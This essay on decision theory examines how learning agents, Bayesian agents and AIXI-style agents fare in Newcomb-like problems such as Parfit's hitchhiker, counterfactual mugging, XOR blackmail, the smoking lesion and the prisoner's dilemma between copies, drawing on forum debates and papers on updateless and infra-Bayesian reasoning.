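The best case for calling it only a way of learning is that the traveller uses the same running average as before and has no theory about predictors. He has only changed what he counts as an option, and every learner has to divide its experience into options somehow. Both standard theories can favour planning to pay at the start of the round. CDT favours it if he fixes his plan before the driver judges him, because the plan then causes her to give him a ride. EDT favours it because most rounds in which he has that plan end with him in town.

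The best case for the other answer concerns what happens after the ride. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the forum post that introduced updateless theory, Wei Dai imagines an agent as an algorithm that receives an input, containing all its memories and sensations, and must return an output. The algorithm considers every program it cares about, meaning every way the world might run, and chooses the output that would make those programs go best on the whole. Even if the input rules out a program, the algorithm doesn't set that program's probability to zero. The traveller does much the same if, once in town, he still counts the rounds in which the driver left him behind. If he updated on being in town, he would drop those rounds and refuse, because refusing has the better average per visit.

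The second case seems to me to describe the final step better, but the first is right about everything before it.

The traveller learns both sets of averages in the ordinary way, and both are correct, so he cannot learn from further experience which set to act on in town. A machine that cannot reconsider its plan never faces that question, but an agent that maximises expected utility afresh at each step does, and it will refuse to pay. To pay, it needs either a way of binding itself or a rule that neither standard theory supplies.

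Dai shows that his theory can reproduce learning from one round to the next, so such learning does not distinguish a whole-plan learner from an updateless agent. In one of his examples, the agent must give the probability that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls is red. Its best plan is to name the fraction of red balls among those left, which is also the probability that Bayes' rule gives. An updateless agent could likewise have a plan for the whole series of rides, under which it tries both policies and keeps the better one.

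In a forum debate over a similar puzzle, a defender of EDT argued that one should count payoffs only after the agent has seen what is in front of it, and that taking the money is then best. His opponent compared this to choosing a bet that wins only on a six over a bet that wins on one through five, because the die might come up six. The comparison applies to someone choosing a plan beforehand. It doesn't settle what the traveller should do in town, because he can still decide to keep his money, while a gambler can't change his bet after the roll.

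### Selection in a population

Few travellers could learn from being stranded in a real desert, because it could kill them. A population can still do whole-plan learning, even if no individual learns anything. If each member has a fixed disposition and those who do well leave more offspring, selection favours the dispositions with higher average payoffs, counting the rounds that end badly.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates such a population with the transparent boxes. The large reward was 10,000, the small one 1,000, and the predictor was right 99 per cent of the time. The simulation began with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half following Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). The CDT agents always took both boxes when they saw them full. The FDT agents used the predictor's true accuracy to calculate the expected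 payoffs of the two plans, and followed the better one.

Every agent played 100 rounds in each generation. The program then copied 1 per cent of the agents at random, favouring high earners, and removed 1 per cent at random, with low earners more likely to go. It also gave 0.1 per cent of the agents a random type. FDT agents quickly took over. Even when the population began with only CDT agents, it reached the same state within 200 generations.

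This is expected from the payoffs, since an FDT agent averaged 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 a round and a CDT agent averaged 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100.

Topper then drew the rewards at random between 1 and 1,000,000 and the accuracy between 0.5 and 1, and ran the simulation six times for 500 generations. FDT agents quickly came to dominate in only three of the runs. This does not show a weakness in their rule, because with accuracy p, leaving the small reward behind is better only if the ratio of the small reward to the large one is below 2 − 1/p. Random draws should meet this condition about 61 per cent of the time. Otherwise FDT agents also take both boxes and earn the same as CDT agents, so selection cannot favour either.

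The simulation doesn't show that a population needs FDT. In this game, Topper didn't include a type that always leaves the small reward behind without calculating anything. At 99 per cent accuracy, such a type would have earned as much as the FDT agents, so selection would not have favoured either. He also left out EDT because of its known problems and unpopularity, but this matters little here, since an EDT agent also takes both boxes once it sees them full.

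Topper hoped that selection would dissolve some of the philosophical dispute about rationality. He acknowledges the objection that it makes no sense to lower the chance of landing in a bad situation once one is already in it. Selection doesn't answer this objection, because it depends on a disposition's results over all rounds, not just on what happens after an agent lands in the bad situation. The agents that survive selection pay, even though each would be $1,000 richer if he refused.

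He also argues that people live in something like this environment. Poker players study faces because faces can reveal intentions, and norms such as honour may have evolved because others can partly see who is trustworthy. That is plausible, but his simulation assumes that agents reveal their intentions, so it is not evidence about people.

### Reputation and pledges

The puzzle largely disappears if the driver goes by past conduct, for example by asking around in town whether the traveller paid last time. Paying then costs him $1,000 but secures a later ride, so any agent with a little patience will pay. The same reasoning applied to the predictor that read the record of past choices. Even situation-by-situation learning leads to paying, provided that the learner credits each act with later payoffs.

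A Bayesian agent may also pay a driver who foresees its choices, because it mistakes her for one who remembers its past choices. In the usual model classes, an observation can depend on earlier acts but not on later ones, so the agent can suppose that the ride depends on what it did last time, but not on what it will do in town. If the agent seldom changes its conduct, the two hypotheses predict nearly the same rides, and a patient agent will pay to protect a reputation that the driver never consults. Topper similarly says that planning to refuse harms the agent's reputation in the present round, because the driver can partly foresee the refusal.

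The traveller can also learn to commit himself to paying if, while in the desert, he can sign a pledge that a court will enforce, and the driver always takes someone who has signed. Because the ride comes after signing, an ordinary learner can credit signing with the rescue. He averages $999,000 less the cost of signing if he signs and $100,000 if he doesn't, so he learns to sign at any price below $899,000. A whole-plan learner already averages $899,100 a round without a pledge. It would pay at most $99,900 for one, to protect itself against the driver's mistakes.

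A blindfold can serve the same purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent would pay not to see into the transparent boxes, and they find it alarming that an agent should expect information to harm it. With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, an agent that looks will take both boxes whenever they are full and average $101,000. Behind a blindfold it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes one box and averages $900,000. A value-based learner can discover by trial that the blindfold pays more, provided it has the option of putting it on at the start of a round.

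### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, devised a case in which the agent who pays gets nothing in return, unlike the hitchhiker, who has received a ride. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on tails. The problem is whether the agent should pay once the coin has landed tails.

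Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse has an expected value of $0. Nesov stipulates that the agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it cannot commit in advance, and that it will never meet the predictor again. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents following CDT or EDT refuse, while agents following updateless decision theory pay.

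In repeated play, a learner that considers each situation separately soon refuses to pay, because every payment loses $100 and brings nothing in the same round. A learner that evaluates whole plans finds that paying averages $4,950 a round. The same happened in the hitchhiker problem, where refusing looked good in town but led to worse results in the desert.

A symmetrical variant from the same forum shows the pattern more clearly. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays makes $9,900 every round. But if it stops paying on heads, it saves $100 in those rounds and loses the $10,000 only on tails. The reverse holds if it stops paying on tails. A learner that evaluates each situation separately therefore stops paying on both sides and earns nothing.

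The LessWrong Wiki reports Yudkowsky's argument that if the problem recurs, the agent should pay because this raises its chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. The wiki adds that CDT also seems to recommend paying. The argument holds if the predictor bases its forecasts on past answers, since paying is then again an investment. If the predictor forecasts each answer independently of past ones, paying now doesn't affect later forecasts.

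### What experience can reveal about the other side of the coin

Kosoy thought in 2019 that even a learner with incomplete models could not solve counterfactual mugging. Whether the predictor pays on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails, and no hypothesis in the learner's model class describes this dependence. She found it unclear how any agent could learn it from observation. The agent sees whether it is paid $10,000 only on heads, when it cannot see the act the predictor is responding to, and it sees that act only on tails, when the act has no consequences.

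Ordinary exploration supports her claim. Suppose an agent that usually refuses to pay experiments by paying $100 on one in forty tails. The predictor foresees what the agent would have done on tails, so the agent receives $10,000 on about one in forty heads. But it has done nothing in those rounds that it could connect to the money, so the payouts look like luck.

An agent that keeps one plan for many rounds can learn much more easily that paying is better. If it pays for a hundred rounds, it sees about fifty heads, each worth $10,000, and ends up roughly $495,000 ahead, whereas if it refuses for a hundred rounds, it gets nothing. It would almost certainly notice a difference that large, even though it couldn't see it in any single round.

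The agent might still suspect that the predictor only remembers its last answer. It can test this by changing its plan from refusing to paying. Half the time, the next coin flip lands heads, before the agent has had a chance to pay. A predictor that relies on the last answer then gives nothing, while one that forecasts gives $10,000. Twenty such changes provide about ten tests.

Kosoy's argument is therefore right about learners whose models link payoffs only to acts they have performed, but too strong as a claim about all agents. By keeping its plans, an agent may learn exactly how the predictor works, but on tails it still has $100 to lose and nothing to gain. To pay, it must also base its choice on the plan's average payoff.

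### Commitments that expire

Kosoy proposed to fix this by letting the agent commit to paying before the coin toss, in a way the predictor can see. The agent can then observe that it receives $10,000 on heads if it committed to pay, and nothing otherwise. This lets it check the claim about the predictor against experience, and Kosoy thought a learner with incomplete models could then solve the problem. If the coin lands tails, the commitment forces the agent to pay.

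Demski objected that an agent that knows little will make stupid commitments early and may ruin itself permanently. For example, an agent that commits to always paying an impostor who asks for $100 on tails and never gives anything on heads loses an average of $50 a round forever.

Commenters on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If the agent meets the second predictor in a fraction x of rounds and the first in the rest, committing to pay earns (1 − x) × $4,950 a round on average, and committing to refuse earns x × $10,000. Paying is better only if x is below about a third, and an agent in its first round has no idea what x is.

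Kosoy replied that commitments should expire after a finite time. This works well against the impostor. If the predictor is a fraud, a promise to pay for ten rounds costs an average of $500. The agent will almost certainly discover the fraud, because the chance that the coin never lands heads in ten rounds is about one in a thousand. If the predictor is genuine, the same promise earns an average of $49,500. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the agent thinks the offer has more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. A time limit cannot protect an agent from an irreversible first mistake, but Kosoy regarded such traps as a separate problem.

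Demski agreed that expiry does the right thing in most cases, except in games where several agents rush to commit first. He disliked having to choose an arbitrary time limit, and Kosoy suggested that the agent might set the limit itself as it goes along. Demski also noted that, in a scheme he had studied, an agent that chooses its policy after very little thought gets more of the benefits of committing early but takes longer to become good at choosing.

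Kosoy was not convinced that counterfactual mugging is a fair test, so she did not think that every sophisticated agent must be able to commit itself. By her 2021 interview with AXRP, however, she named it among the problems that infra-Bayesianism solves. The solution treats a false forecast as impossible, as in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to refuse, the coin has an even chance of landing tails and exposing the mistake. The agent can therefore disregard that case, and a plan to pay guarantees an average of $4,950. This shows how an agent with the right hypothesis would choose. In a later forum comment, Kosoy said that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the kind of hypotheses that counterfactual mugging requires, though she thought it very likely that one exists.

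As with transparent boxes, the device fails for the hitchhiker if the driver predicts perfectly, because a traveller left in the desert can never prove the driver's forecast wrong. In the same comment, Kosoy leaned towards the view that one shouldn't expect a learner to succeed in such cases. A traveller who reaches town has to discard any hypothesis that implied he never would, and he loses his reason to pay along with it.

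## XOR blackmail and the smoking lesion

A learner that averages payoffs in each situation refuses to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging but pays in XOR blackmail. In all three problems, the opposite choice is the better plan.

### A truthful letter

Yudkowsky and Soares credit XOR blackmail to a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if asked. It sends her a letter asking for the money only if either the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. (XOR, short for "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two things is true.) The letter states this rule, and paying does not affect whether the house has termites.

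Suppose that the game repeats, that termites come in 1 per cent of rounds, and that the predictor foresees every choice:

| Plan | Termites (1% of rounds) | No termites (99% of rounds) | Average cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

The plan doesn't affect how often termites come. It only determines whether the letter arrives in rounds with termites or without them, and the payer spends an extra $990 a round to get her letters when there are no termites.

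EDT nevertheless recommends paying once the letter has come, because paying then means that the house is sound and refusing means that it is infested, so paying is much better news. CDT recommends refusing, because whether she has termites was settled before she chose. Functional decision theory also recommends refusing, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it differs from CDT on what would have happened if she had paid. A causal decision theorist with termites says that she would have received the same letter, had the same termites and lost another $1,000, which would make an infallible predictor wrong. A functional decision theorist says that the letter would not have come.

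In 1981 David Lewis complained, with Newcomb's problem in mind, that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but chose a bad example, since functional decision theory and some other rivals of EDT give the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem. XOR blackmail is a better example in this respect, because functional decision theory gives the same answer as CDT.

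### What a learner makes of its letters

A value-based learner has a choice only when it receives a letter. It loses $1,000 whenever it pays and $1,000,000 whenever it refuses. After trying each once, it ranks paying higher, and further experience never contradicts this.

The learner gets the lesson sooner if it explores. Suppose it habitually refuses but pays as an experiment in one round out of forty. The predictor foresees the experiments and sends a letter in nearly all of those rounds. In the other rounds, it sends one only when there are termites. The learner therefore pays in response to about 72 per cent of the letters it receives. In a hundred rounds, it can expect to pay two or three times and refuse once.

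After the learner switches to paying, the termites come without a letter. It has nothing to decide in those rounds, so the loss lowers its estimate for rounds without a letter but not its estimate for paying. The hitchhiker made the same error when he excluded the rounds in which he was stranded in the desert from his average for refusing.

A whole-plan learner would eventually find that refusing costs less. The plans differ by only $990 a round, while the termites make the cost of a single round vary by about $100,000, so the learner needs roughly 80,000 rounds of each plan before the gap is twice the statistical error. In the hitchhiker problem, where the plans differed by about $800,000 a round, a few tries were usually enough.

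The learner could learn much faster than it does from payoffs alone if it already knew that its plan doesn't affect the termites. It would then only have to notice that letters come in 99 out of 100 rounds when it plans to pay and in one out of 100 when it plans to refuse.

The error also depends on the predictor foreseeing the act itself. Suppose the predictor knows only the agent's probability of paying, and forecasts by a separate random draw with that probability. Once the letter has arrived, whether the agent's own draw comes out "pay" or "refuse" is no evidence about termites. Paying is $1,000 worse than refusing, so a value-based learner drifts towards always refusing, which is the best policy. With the same kind of predictor, this kind of learner also learns CDT's answer in Newcomb's problem, but there it is the worst policy.

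A predictor that assumes the agent will do what it did with its last letter is also harmless to a learner that tracks its own record. Given the record, the agent knows what the letter means before it chooses, so paying costs $1,000, gains nothing in that round, and leads to more letters later. But with either of these predictors, the letter is sometimes false, because the agent may not do what the predictor forecast.

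### Kosoy's argument for refusing

In her comment on Finnveden's post, Kosoy claimed that any reinforcement learner would one-box, but she did not extend the claim to XOR blackmail. She wrote that classical reinforcement learning guarantees little in that problem because the environment contains the predictor and is therefore more complex than the agent. She proposed a learner that chooses based on the payoffs its incomplete models guarantee.

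In her version, each round has three steps. A letter arrives or doesn't, the agent pays or doesn't, and the termites appear or don't. Let p be the chance of termites in a round and c their cost. She compared two incomplete models:

Φ₁: termites come with probability p, whether or not a letter arrived and whether or not the agent paid.

Φ₂: if the agent pays, termites will not come.

Neither model specifies when letters arrive. Φ₁ guarantees an agent that refuses to pay an average payoff of −pc, however many letters it receives. Φ₂ is causally false, but Kosoy noted that it agrees with everything the agent observes, since termites never follow a payment. Yet Φ₂ guarantees only −c, because the agent has nobody to pay when no letter arrives, and Φ₂ doesn't rule out termites then.

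With the figures used above, the guarantees of the two plans are:

| Plan | Guaranteed under Φ₁ | Guaranteed under Φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −$10,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Pay | −$11,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Under Φ₁, the worst case for a payer is a letter in every round. Φ₂ adds the same amount to both plans whatever its prior probability, so it cannot influence the choice, even though no observation ever refutes it. Refusing therefore comes out ahead by $1,000 times the weight of Φ₁.

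Kosoy concluded that an agent with "a learnable prior that includes Φ₁" will converge to a payoff of at least −pc, which is −$10,000 here. An agent that would pay in a fraction x of rounds loses $10,000 + $990x on average, so x must shrink towards zero, meaning the agent comes to refuse in almost every round.

### What the argument needs

Φ₁ cannot be quite what Kosoy's wording suggests. An agent that refuses to pay finds termites after every letter and never finds them without a letter. If Φ₁ assigned termites a probability of 1 per cent after each letter, the probability of finding them after each of three letters would be one in a million, and the agent would have to discard the model.

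Φ₁ is not refuted if it is a claim, made before the round starts, about the round as a whole. The claim is that termites come with probability p on any plan, and that the letters may be related to them in any way. This is true of the blackmail game, and a refuser can still count on an expected payoff of −pc. The model's incompleteness matters here, because an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to specify how likely termites are after a letter and so cannot leave that relation open.

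The agent must also rate its plans as they looked before the letter came. Kosoy dismissed Φ₂ because the agent doesn't know whether a letter will arrive, but a homeowner holding the letter knows that it has. If she drops the case in which no letter came and recalculates the guarantees, they are −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing under Φ₂. Under the corrected Φ₁, which now allows termites to be certain, they are −$1,001,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing. She would then pay unless she gave Φ₁ more than 999 times the weight of Φ₂.

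Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this because it still counts what the plan would have yielded if the letter had not come. The argument for refusing to pay therefore works for an agent that evaluates its whole plan, but not for one that conditions on the letter in the usual way and then looks for the best guaranteed outcome.

The rest of the prior matters too. In a third model, the letter is a genuine warning that comes only when termites are on their way, in 1 per cent of rounds, and paying stops them. The plan to pay would then cost an average of only $10 a round. This model fits everything a habitual refuser sees, so an agent that takes it seriously ought to try paying. But once the agent does so, letters arrive in almost every round. If the model were true, two in a row would have a chance of one in 10,000. The agent can therefore learn that the model is false for a few thousand dollars,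 if it keeps to the plan to pay for a few rounds.

A smaller error in the model is harder to correct. Suppose the model accounts for letters arriving in nearly every round but wrongly predicts that planning to pay lowers the termite rate from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Under that model, paying would save an average of $2,000 a round and cost about $990. Even an agent that already knew the usual rate would need to pay for around 10,000 rounds to tell 0.8 from 1 per cent with any confidence. Kosoy's conclusion concerns an agent whose discount factor approaches 1, for which the losses over those rounds matter little. An agent with a shorter horizon may well go on paying.

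### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980, involves no predictor. It imagines a world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99 per cent of those who have it, while 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not getting the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

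CDT recommends smoking, since abstaining does not protect her. EDT recommends abstaining if smoking is evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares show that, for both theories, the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. The lesion corresponds to the agent's predisposition, the cancer to the forecast, and smoking to two-boxing. They credit the insight to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper dealt with earlier problems of the same kind. Gibbard and Harper's argument implies that a rational agent cannot both take one box and smoke.

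To repeat the problem, suppose that each round is a fresh life in which the agent has the lesion with probability one half. What a value-based learner comes to believe depends on how it came to smoke in the rounds it learns from:

| What decides whether the agent smokes | Cancer when smoking | Cancer when abstaining | Average value of smoking | Average value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 50% | 50% | $501,000 | $500,000 |
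| A craving: smokes 90% of the time with the lesion, 10% without | 89.2% | 10.8% | $109,000 | $892,000 |
| The coin in half the rounds, the craving in the other half | 69.6% | 30.4% | $305,000 | $696,000 |

Choosing by coin flip works like a randomised trial. The result doesn't depend on the lesion, so smokers and abstainers have equal rates of cancer and differ only in the $1,000 of pleasure from smoking. A learner that explores this way learns to smoke. If the craving influences the choice, smokers get cancer more often, so smoking looks harmful and the learner abstains.

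At these stakes, the trial gives the right answer only if randomisation is almost perfect and the run is very long. If the lesion raises the agent's chance of smoking by just over a tenth of a percentage point, from about 49.95 to 50.05 per cent, the averages favour abstaining. Even with a perfect coin, the learner needs about two million tries of each act to distinguish the $1,000 from the variation in who gets cancer.

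In principle, though, a learner that explores by coin toss will both take one box and smoke, which Gibbard and Harper's argument treats as incompatible. It takes one box against a predictor that foresees the coin because the box's contents vary with the toss, and it smokes because cancer doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish a predictor, which responds to the agent's decision, from a lesion, which doesn't. They argue for this distinction by noting that a causal decision theorist would gladly commit in advance to taking one box but wouldn't bother to commit to not smoking. An agent using their theory must already know which kind of process it faces, whereas the learner finds out by experiment.

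XOR blackmail is harder for this learner because the agent's coin affects whether it gets a letter but not whether it has termites, just as the coin doesn't affect cancer in the smoking lesion problem. If the agent looked at all rounds, it would find that its coin had no effect on the termites. But it looks only at rounds with a letter, where it finds a perfect correlation between the coin and the termites. The predictor created that correlation by choosing which rounds get a letter.

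### When experiments carry the correlation

Exploration doesn't help if the hidden cause also determines which action the learner tries. Suppose the learner follows its estimates in 19 rounds out of 20, and in the remaining round it follows the craving, smoking if it has the lesion and abstaining if it doesn't. While it habitually abstains, it smokes only in rounds with the lesion, and smoking averages $11,000 against about $513,000 for abstaining. If it habitually smoked, it would abstain only in rounds without the lesion, and abstaining would average $990,000. The learner ends up abstaining either way and gives up $1,000 a round for no benefit.

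Yudkowsky and Soares describe a simpler case with the same fault. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, after which she needs a medical check that costs $1,000. If an evidential decision theorist believes that she almost always takes the $1, she treats taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. That choice keeps her belief accurate.

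A learner that never experimented could fall into this trap, because it would end up $900 poorer each time it took the $100. Deliberate experiments can get it out. If it tries taking the $100 in one round out of a hundred, and rays strike once in a million rounds, taking the $100 earns it about $99.90 on average.

Noticing the craving before choosing also helps the smoker. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this idea to defend EDT in 1984, in an argument known as the tickle defence. If the lesion works through a desire that the agent can feel, then once she notices the desire, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. A learner can apply this by treating "craving" and "no craving" as separate situations. If the craving is a perfect indicator of the lesion, smoking averages $11,000 and abstaining $10,000 when the learner feels the craving, and $991,000 and $990,000 when it doesn't.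 The learner still has to act against its craving occasionally, at times determined by something other than the lesion.

This kind of self-knowledge does not help with the blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an evidential decision theorist pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows she will pay. Dividing the learner's rounds into finer categories would not change its averages either, because in every round with a letter, there are termites if it refuses and none if it pays.

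They also consider the smoking lesion unfair to EDT. Nobody would smoke in a population of evidential decision theorists, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The agent's belief in a correlation must therefore come from people who decide in some other way. A learner trained on other people's medical records will abstain because of a correlation that its own choices might not show, whereas a learner that decides by coin toss and learns from the results will not abstain for this reason.

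### Two versions of EDT

If a craving influences a series of choices, it is unclear how much of her own behavior an evidential agent should treat as evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) addresses this question for agents that alternate between acting and observing. A hidden state s, such as a lesion, may influence both their actions and their observations. The agents receive an accurate model of this setup at the start and only have to plan with it, so the results concern the decision theories and not learning.

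When such an agent considers its next act, it needs a probability for each hidden state. EDT turns out to have two natural ways of supplying it, and CDT only one:

action-evidential: P(s | history, next act)

policy-evidential: P(s | history, next act and all planned later acts)

causal: P(s | history)

An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent also counts the actions it would take later, including in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues prove that two versions of CDT, one that intervenes on the next action and one that intervenes on the whole plan, give the same predictions for the next observation. An intervention is not evidence about anything that came before it, so planned later interventions cannot change the prediction of an earlier event.

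Their example replaces the lesion with a parasite that makes people fond of cats, because everyone knows that smoking causes cancer. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of the parasite. In the sequential version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it safely. If the agent doesn't go to the doctor, it may meet a kitten.

| Agent | Sees the doctor | Strokes the kitten |
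|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | Yes | No |
| Policy-evidential | No | No |
| Causal | Yes | Yes |

The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it takes its plan not to stroke any kitten as a sign that it is healthy, even before a kitten appears. The action-evidential agent doesn't draw this conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it still thinks the doctor is worth the fee. Everitt and colleagues judge theories by the utility they obtain. They conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer, because both versions of EDT lose here and CDT loses in Newcomb's problem.

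An agent following policy-evidential theory would also pay in XOR blackmail, even though the theory considers whole plans. The theory conditions on the history, which includes the letter, and the two versions of EDT recommend the same action when only one choice is left. Comparing plans as they stood before the letter arrived protects an agent from the blackmailer, but treating the plan as additional evidence afterwards does not.

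Whole-plan learning can also go wrong in the parasite case. Suppose a learner groups its past rounds by the plan that its conduct happened to fit. Rounds that fit "skip the doctor and leave the kitten alone" would have gone well, because agents with the parasite seldom leave a kitten alone. The learner would then credit the plan with good health that the plan did not cause. It would avoid this mistake by choosing a plan by coin toss at the start of each round and following that plan regardless of what it feels when the kitten appears.

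Everitt and colleagues also found that CDT's recommendations depend on how the modeller describes the agent's ignorance. The modeller can remove the hidden state and treat its effects as chance without changing the probability of any act or observation. Both kinds of evidential agent then choose as before, but the causal agent now makes the same choices as the action-evidential one. The same is true of the learners Kosoy described, because their models contain no hidden cause of their acts. If they learn from rounds in which a craving determined whether they smoked, they will give up smoking even though they follow CDT's rule.

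## The prisoner's dilemma between copies and between learners

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor usually follows a fixed rule and has no payoffs of its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a second player with its own payoffs takes the predictor's place. That player may be a copy of the agent, or another learner, in which case the two try to predict each other.

### A game against a copy

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use these payoffs for an AI agent that plays a single round against an exact copy of itself:

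| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 point more in either column, so CDT recommends it. But an exact copy runs the same program on the same information, so it will make the same choice. The agent will therefore get 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. If R is the probability that the other player chooses as the agent does, EDT's values are:

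V(cooperate) = 2R

V(defect) = R + 3 × (1 − R) = 3 − 2R

EDT recommends cooperating if R is above 0.75. This threshold is higher than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because the other player's cooperation is worth only twice as much as the extra point from defecting, while the full box is worth a thousand times as much as the extra $1,000.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. Suppose each player gets $1,000 for defecting and $1,000,000 if the other cooperates. Each then faces the same payoffs as in Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis called defecting "ratting" because he thought it rational, though he admitted that view was controversial.

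The prisoner's dilemma matches Newcomb's problem only if each player expects the other to make the same choice. Two strangers may have no reason to expect this, and at R = 0.5 evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends defecting.

Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had underrated his own points. Leslie wrote that an agent with an exact double in the other half of the universe can throw a stone and thereby ensure that the double throws one too. He called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as true causation for getting things done. Even if he is right about exact doubles, a player who merely resembles the agent might still choose differently, so the agent's choice does not ensure the other player's.

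Now suppose the copies play repeatedly and both are value-based learners. If they also share their random numbers, they make the same choice every time, even when exploring. Cooperating then always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1, so both learn to cooperate, just as a learner learns to one-box when the predictor foresees every choice.

If each copy draws its own random numbers, it is in the same position as a learner whose predictor knows only its probabilities. Both copies drift towards defecting and end up with 1 point a round, instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated. If the copies' draws coincide in a share s of rounds and are independent in the rest, cooperating averages 2s − 1 points more than defecting, whatever the probability p of cooperating. Learners of this kind therefore need their draws to coincide in more than half the rounds to learn to cooperate.

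Independent draws also give the copies different experiences, so they soon stop being exact copies. Each one then faces another learner.

### When the other player learns too

A Bayesian agent can learn to predict another player only if its model class includes that player's policy. If the other player is also Bayesian, its policy depends on its own model class, which must in turn include the first agent's policy. In game theory, an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they assign nonzero probability to the other players' actual policies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses of agents who use that class.

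*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of policies that works. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma forever. In each round, both get 3/4 if they cooperate and 1/4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One policy has no set round, so it defects only after the other player does.

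An agent with these beliefs does best if it defects just before the other player does. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and it thinks the other player will either defect next round or never defect first. It should then defect now only if it is about 90 per cent sure that the other will defect next round. If it is less sure, defecting risks losing a long run of cooperation to gain a quarter of a point. Whatever its exact beliefs, its best reply is to cooperate up to some point and then defect forever, a strategy already in the class. Leike and colleagues conclude that two such agents either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, both defect forever.

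This arrangement fails if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. After a defection, an agent may want to cooperate again in case the other player is using tit-for-tat, but no policy in the original class ever resumes cooperating.

Adding the missing policy doesn't fix the problem. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, if agent 2 adds agent 1's policy to its class, agent 2's beliefs change and so does its best policy. Agent 1 may not have that new policy in its class, and if agent 1 adds the policy, its best policy may change again. The class has to be large enough from the start to contain the best replies that it produces.

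### AIXI outside its own world

The same problem affects AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal Bayesian agent. Its model class covers every computable environment and also includes programs whose output may stop. Each environment's initial weight halves for every extra bit in its shortest description, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI takes the act with the highest expected discounted reward, assuming that it will also act optimally later.

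AIXI predicts its observations but not its own actions, which its models of the environment take as inputs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions the common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him.

AIXI considers every environment in its class, but no program in that class can compute what AIXI does. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the class, and the usual guarantee that AIXI's predictions become accurate doesn't apply. Two AIXIs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might still predict each other well, but this isn't guaranteed.

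### An oracle for programs that predict each other

If two programs simulate each other, neither may ever finish. A program could also ask for a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite. To avoid both problems, Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced an imaginary oracle in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can ask it whether another program outputs 1 with probability greater than a number p, even if that other program consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random when the probability equals p.

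A program can ask an oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, and then output whichever the oracle says is less likely. Any fixed answer from the oracle would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

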